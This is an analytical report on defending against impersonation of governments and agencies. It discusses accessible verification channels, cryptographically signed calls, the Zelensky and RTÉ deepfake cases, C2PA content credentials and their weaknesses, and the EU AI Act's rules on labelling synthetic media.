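Participants described several ways that signing in failed. One had to leave the login page to fetch an emailed code, and when she returned the site made her start again and sent a new code. Others struggled to photograph an identity document because they could not see whether it was in the frame. One participant could not upload a usable picture and lost access to her benefit letters and notifications. If official mail moved into a secure inbox, she would miss genuine messages altogether.

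Paper letters are not a simple substitute. Some participants needed a sighted person to help with forms, which exposed their Social Security numbers to the helper. Several relied mainly on the phone to deal with the SSA, so they are especially vulnerable to cloned voices and would lose the most if they stopped answering calls. Early in 2025 the SSA announced that it would stop verifying identity by phone for many services. After protests, it exempted people applying for disability benefits or Medicare from having to appear in person.

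The Australian app's call check might be awkward for people who rely on a screen reader, because they would have to listen to the software read the screen aloud while the caller was talking. A helpline such as Singapore's requires no screen. A spoken password could also work. One participant's family had agreed on code words in case someone cloned a relative's voice, and British energy companies let vulnerable customers choose a password that visiting staff must give. An agency could offer the same for phone calls, although it would have to stop criminals from stealing the passwords.

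Oommen and Sharma's interviews show what kinds of barriers exist, but they are too few to show how common each one is. An agency that lets people check messages by app, by phone or on paper would exclude fewer people than one that offers only an app.

### Cryptographic proof of who is calling

Pothapala and colleagues propose building confirmation into the call, so that nobody has to open an app. Each organisation would publish a record on Ethereum, a public blockchain, listing its public key, authorised phone numbers and current status. When a caller claims to represent the organisation, the phone sends the caller's system a fresh random number. The system signs this number, along with the organisation's identifier, the time and the line the call is using, and sends back the signature. The phone looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature, then checks that the organisation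 has not withdrawn the caller's credentials.

The random number stops a criminal from replaying an answer recorded during an earlier call. A cloned voice doesn't help either, because the criminal still lacks the secret key. The organisation itself proves that the call is its own, whereas signed caller ID relies on a phone company to vouch for the number.

The design also tries to limit how often the phone rejects genuine calls. If the phone can't find out whether a credential is still valid, it reports the status as unknown and does not treat the call as fake. It also does not treat a call as fake because the credential has expired, since an employee's access may only have lapsed over a weekend.

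The prototype passed all 27 automated tests, but these ran in a simulated environment, without real phone calls or members of the public. Someone would still have to decide which organisations may register, and a careless registrar could give a criminal a verified government name, much as Lingo gave its highest rating to the fake Biden calls. As with India's reserved number range, a call without proof would be suspicious only once nearly every agency used the system.

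## Signed official video and labels on synthetic media

A fake public statement from a government can reach millions of people, far more than a fake call or text. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers released a fake video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainians to surrender.

### The fake surrender video

Hackers spread a false surrender message through Ukrainian media. *Russian War Report* (2022), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, describes the message in a television network's news ticker and a video repeating it on hacked Ukrainian websites. The hacked channel, Ukraine 24, also broadcast the video, according to IFLScience's *Hacked Ukrainian TV Station Plays Laughably Bad Volodymyr Zelenskyy Deepfake*. A pro-Kremlin Telegram channel shared the file, whose metadata dated it to two hours before the upload. Users of VKontakte,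 a Russian social network similar to Facebook, then passed it on.

Zelensky replied to the fake video the same day with a short video of his own, calling the messages a childish provocation. In Fortune (2022), John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, which investigates digital attacks, said the fake failed because it was unconvincing and Zelensky could reply fast. Meta also removed it from its platforms.

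A Ukrainian government communications centre had also warned people on Facebook that they might see Zelensky surrender on television and that the video would be fake. This works like a tax office's promise never to ask for gift cards. The warning carried little risk because the government had no plans to surrender, so there was no genuine message for people to reject by mistake.

Better software has since removed the most obvious weakness of the 2022 Zelensky fake. In August 2026, fake videos of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news (2026), in *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers*. A fast reply also works only if people believe it. In 2022, some Russian commenters suggested that Zelensky had posted the surrender video himself and then changed his mind.

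### A fake bulletin from Ireland's state broadcaster

Three days before Ireland's October 2025 presidential election, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted what looked like a bulletin from RTÉ, the state broadcaster. An imitation of a real newsreader announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and an imitation of Connolly confirmed it. The video also included a claim that the election had been cancelled.

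People watched the Irish presidential deepfake more than 30,000 times, according to Pinsent Masons' *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights*. RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* reports that some commenters seemed to believe it. Barry Scannell, a lawyer on the government's AI advisory council, wrote that he had checked other news sites before he thought to look at the page that posted it. The page had "AI" in its name, so even a specialist could overlook a plain clue to the video's origin.

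Connolly won the election. Nobody measured how many of her supporters stayed at home, so the result shows only that the fake did not make her lose. Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that Vijay Rangarajan, the head of the British election regulator, believes a similar fake in Britain would move "a significant amount of votes". The Irish case neither confirms nor refutes this prediction.

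The response was much slower than Zelensky's. Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, told a parliamentary committee that his office had caught the video "within minutes" (RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*). But The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports that it stayed online for almost 12 hours. The two accounts can both be true if Meta was slow to act. Rangarajan's office is developing a system to alert candidates within three hours of a significant fake appearing. Candidates would then have to publish a denial and persuade the platform to act.

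### How content credentials work

Officials can also give people a way to recognise genuine videos. The main standard for this, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

The ministry's software computes a hash of the video file, a short string of characters derived from its contents. Anyone who runs the same calculation on an identical file gets the same hash, but changing the minister's words produces a different one. The software stores the hash in a record called a manifest, along with details such as who made the video, which tools they used and whether they used AI.

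The ministry then signs the manifest with a secret key, much as HMRC signs its email. It attaches a certificate, issued by a certification authority, that ties the key to the ministry, as in signed caller ID. Another authority may vouch for that one, and so on up to one on a list of trusted authorities. C2PA (2025) compares this chain to the one that web browsers use to check websites.

A viewer opens the video in a checking tool, or a social media platform runs the check automatically. The tool recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then checks the signature and follows the certificates to the trusted list. If everything matches, it shows the signer's name and the recorded history.

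### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the record is true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

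A signature can show who issued a video, but not whether its pictures are real. This limit matters less for official statements than for news photographs, because someone watching a minister announce a curfew mainly needs to know whether the ministry issued the announcement. In September 2026 Russia shared an AI-generated selfie of President Vladimir Putin, according to Euronews' *Politicians' AI-use on the rise as Russia shares fake Putin selfie* (2026). A government could sign such an image, and the signature would correctly identify an official source.

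The name in the certificate also needs care, because a criminal who obtains a certificate for an organisation with a name very like a ministry's could sign fakes that pass every check. Email from look-alike domains can pass authentication checks in the same way.

The standard has technical weaknesses as well. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested it and concluded that nobody should yet rely on it for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. Their team included a researcher from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency. They found three faults that would matter for official media:

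- **Withdrawn certificates.** Checking tools do not have to find out whether the issuer has revoked a certificate. A photographer showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool called it invalid. A thief who stole a ministry's key might therefore be able to use it after the ministry had reported the theft.
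- **Replaceable dates.** An attacker can replace the timestamp on a signed file without detection. Someone could present a genuine evacuation order from an earlier flood as new.
- **Expiry.** Some signed files stop passing the check within months, although nobody has altered them.

Later versions of the standard have fixed some of these problems, but the April 2026 version fixed none of the remaining ones. Young and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that a secure signature combined with an invisible watermark can give highly reliable results. Their report comes from Microsoft, which helped found C2PA and so has an interest in the standard's success, but they also concede that advanced attackers such as states will be able to defeat all the current methods. A fake surrender video in wartime may well come from such an attacker.

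### The missing-signature problem

An unsigned video may be fake, or it may be genuine but never signed by its publisher. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* notes that missing credentials "leave origin unresolved". A viewer can treat an unsigned video as suspicious only if genuine publishers sign nearly everything and the signatures reach the viewer.

Suppose 1,000 videos in a government's name are circulating and 50 of them are unsigned fakes. The table shows what happens as the share of genuine videos that arrive with their signature rises.

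| Genuine videos that arrive signed | Genuine videos that arrive unsigned | Chance that an unsigned video is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 665 | 7% |
| 90% | 95 | 34% |
| 99% | about 10 | 84% |

If 50 of 1,000 videos presented as official are fake and 30 per cent of the genuine ones are signed, a person who rejects every unsigned video avoids all 50 fakes but also rejects 665 genuine videos. If 99 per cent of the genuine videos are signed, the same person rejects only about ten of them. India's reserved number range for official calls has the same difficulty if many genuine calls come from other numbers.

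Signing every video at the source would not be enough, because files often lose their signed records before they reach viewers. Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove these records, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). When a platform strips the record, a genuine signed statement looks the same as an unsigned one. Filming a screen also creates a new file without the ministry's signature. A camera that signs its own footage would give that file a valid record, but the signature would identify the camera rather than the ministry.

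*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that an attacker can also remove the record on purpose. Someone might do this to discredit a genuine video, but the maker of a fake has no record to remove.

An invisible watermark can sometimes restore a lost manifest. It encodes an identifying number in slight changes to the picture or sound, and a checking tool uses that number to find a stored copy of the manifest. A watermark often survives compression that destroys an attached manifest, though skilled attackers can remove it.

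Platforms may also strip fewer records in future. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). Young and colleagues describe a Californian law that requires large platforms, from January 2027, to keep records that meet recognised standards, where technically feasible, and to let users inspect them.

Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. An attacker might use AI to change a trivial background detail in a video of a real speech, so that a checking tool correctly reports that it was edited with AI. Viewers who see only a short label might then dismiss the whole speech. The report therefore recommends showing which part of the picture changed.

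### Governments that have tried signing

In February 2024, shortly after the fake Biden robocall, the White House said it wanted to verify its own releases cryptographically. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, said a method was "in the works", according to Business Insider's *The White House wants to 'cryptographically verify' videos of Joe Biden* (2024). The White House does not appear to have launched it before Biden left office in January 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had called for ways to establish the authenticity of the federal government's digital content.

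That same month, the US Department of Defense published guidance in which security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada encouraged organisations to prepare for content credentials. Official use has since been small-scale.

Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, who oversees the state's elections, began a pilot of Content Credentials in January 2025 with Microsoft and Truepic, an image verification company. Fontes compared the credentials to a "blue checkmark for photos and videos", according to Hoodline's *Arizona Secretary of State Adrian Fontes Initiates Content Credentials to Combat Deepfakes* (2025). His office signed photographs of the legislature's opening day. A year later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that one of the pilot's images no longer passed the check, although the file had not changed. A voter who relied on the check might have rejected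 a genuine official photograph.

The American embassy in Guinea began adding credentials and invisible watermarks to its images after deepfakes of the French ambassador and Guinean politicians circulated there (Content Authenticity Initiative, *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation with digital watermarks*).

The British government began a trial on 6 October 2026. Government Communications said in *Content Credentials* that the trial would cover some digital content over the following weeks and that people could check this content with Adobe's Inspect tool. The same tool accepted the Nikon camera's revoked certificate and rejected the unchanged Arizona image. Because the trial covers only some content, an unsigned government video is also still likely to be genuine.

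None of these programmes covers a whole government's output, so viewers can't yet draw any conclusion from a missing signature.

### Europe's labels on synthetic media

The European Union has taken the opposite approach and requires people to mark what is synthetic. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed other parts of the Act but left most of this article in place, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Three of its duties could affect official impersonation:

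| Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that supply AI generators | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Those who use AI to make deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
| Those responsible for AI systems that talk to people | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |

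Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the dates for marking. The other two duties had no grace period, and satire and art have a lighter disclosure duty, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*. Fines for breaches can reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An obvious objection to labelling rules is that criminals will not label their fakes. Someone already committing fraud has little reason to fear a fine for not disclosing a cloned voice, and European regulators would struggle to collect one from a scam centre in Cambodia.

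The marking duty only partly solves the problem, because it applies to the company that supplies the generator. A criminal who buys a voice from a commercial service may get a marked recording without knowing it, and many scammers would probably not bother to remove the mark. But others could use a generator that adds no mark. Marks can also be removed. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed audio watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Visible marks are even easier to remove, and by October 2025 tools for erasing them from videos made with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, were widespread online.

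Labels also depend on platforms showing them and viewers noticing them. YouTube labelled the fake RTÉ videos as synthetic, but Facebook did not. In December 2025 a fake television report of a military coup in France got more than 16 million views on Facebook, according to Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'*. Meta at first refused President Emmanuel Macron's request to remove it. Three days after Macron learned of the video, it carried only a small notice that it "may have been digitally created or altered" (Misbar (2025)).

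An African head of state believed the report and sent Macron a worried message on Facebook, according to heise online's *Fake news about coup*. Whether he saw the notice is unknown. He learned the truth by asking Macron, which few other viewers could do.

A missing label is as hard to interpret as a missing signature. If most synthetic videos carry labels, people may assume that an unlabelled fake is real. Governments want people to recognise what they publish, so they can solve the problem of missing signatures by signing all of it. Labelling can't become universal in the same way, because the people who make the most harmful fakes want to avoid it.

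Like a detector of synthetic voices, a label on synthetic media can't show whether a message is official, because a health ministry's own AI-generated vaccination video would also need the label.

Synthetic media is hard to recognise, which is an obstacle to stricter laws. According to *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026), British ministers rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians in December 2026 because there is no reliable way to tell what AI has made.

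### Why neither approach reaches a phone call

Content credentials need a file or data stream that can carry them. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists images, recorded and live video, audio files and documents among the supported formats. An ordinary phone call sends only sound and a set-up message containing the caller's number, so it cannot carry credentials, and the phone has no software to check them. If an agency played a signed recording over the phone, the signature would not reach the recipient. Proving that a live call is official requires a check on the call itself, such as signed caller ID or the Australian tax office's app.

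Europe's machine-readable marks have a slightly better chance, because a watermark is part of the sound. But the watermark would have to survive the phone network's compression, and the recipient's phone would need software to detect it. A duty to mark synthetic audio might have helped investigators confirm where the fake Biden recording came from, but it would not have changed what voters heard.

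The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI applies to automated voice agents on the phone. A tax office that uses one will have to disclose it, but criminals who use them won't. People who have learned to associate artificial voices with fraud may then hang up on the tax office and trust a caller who claims to be human.
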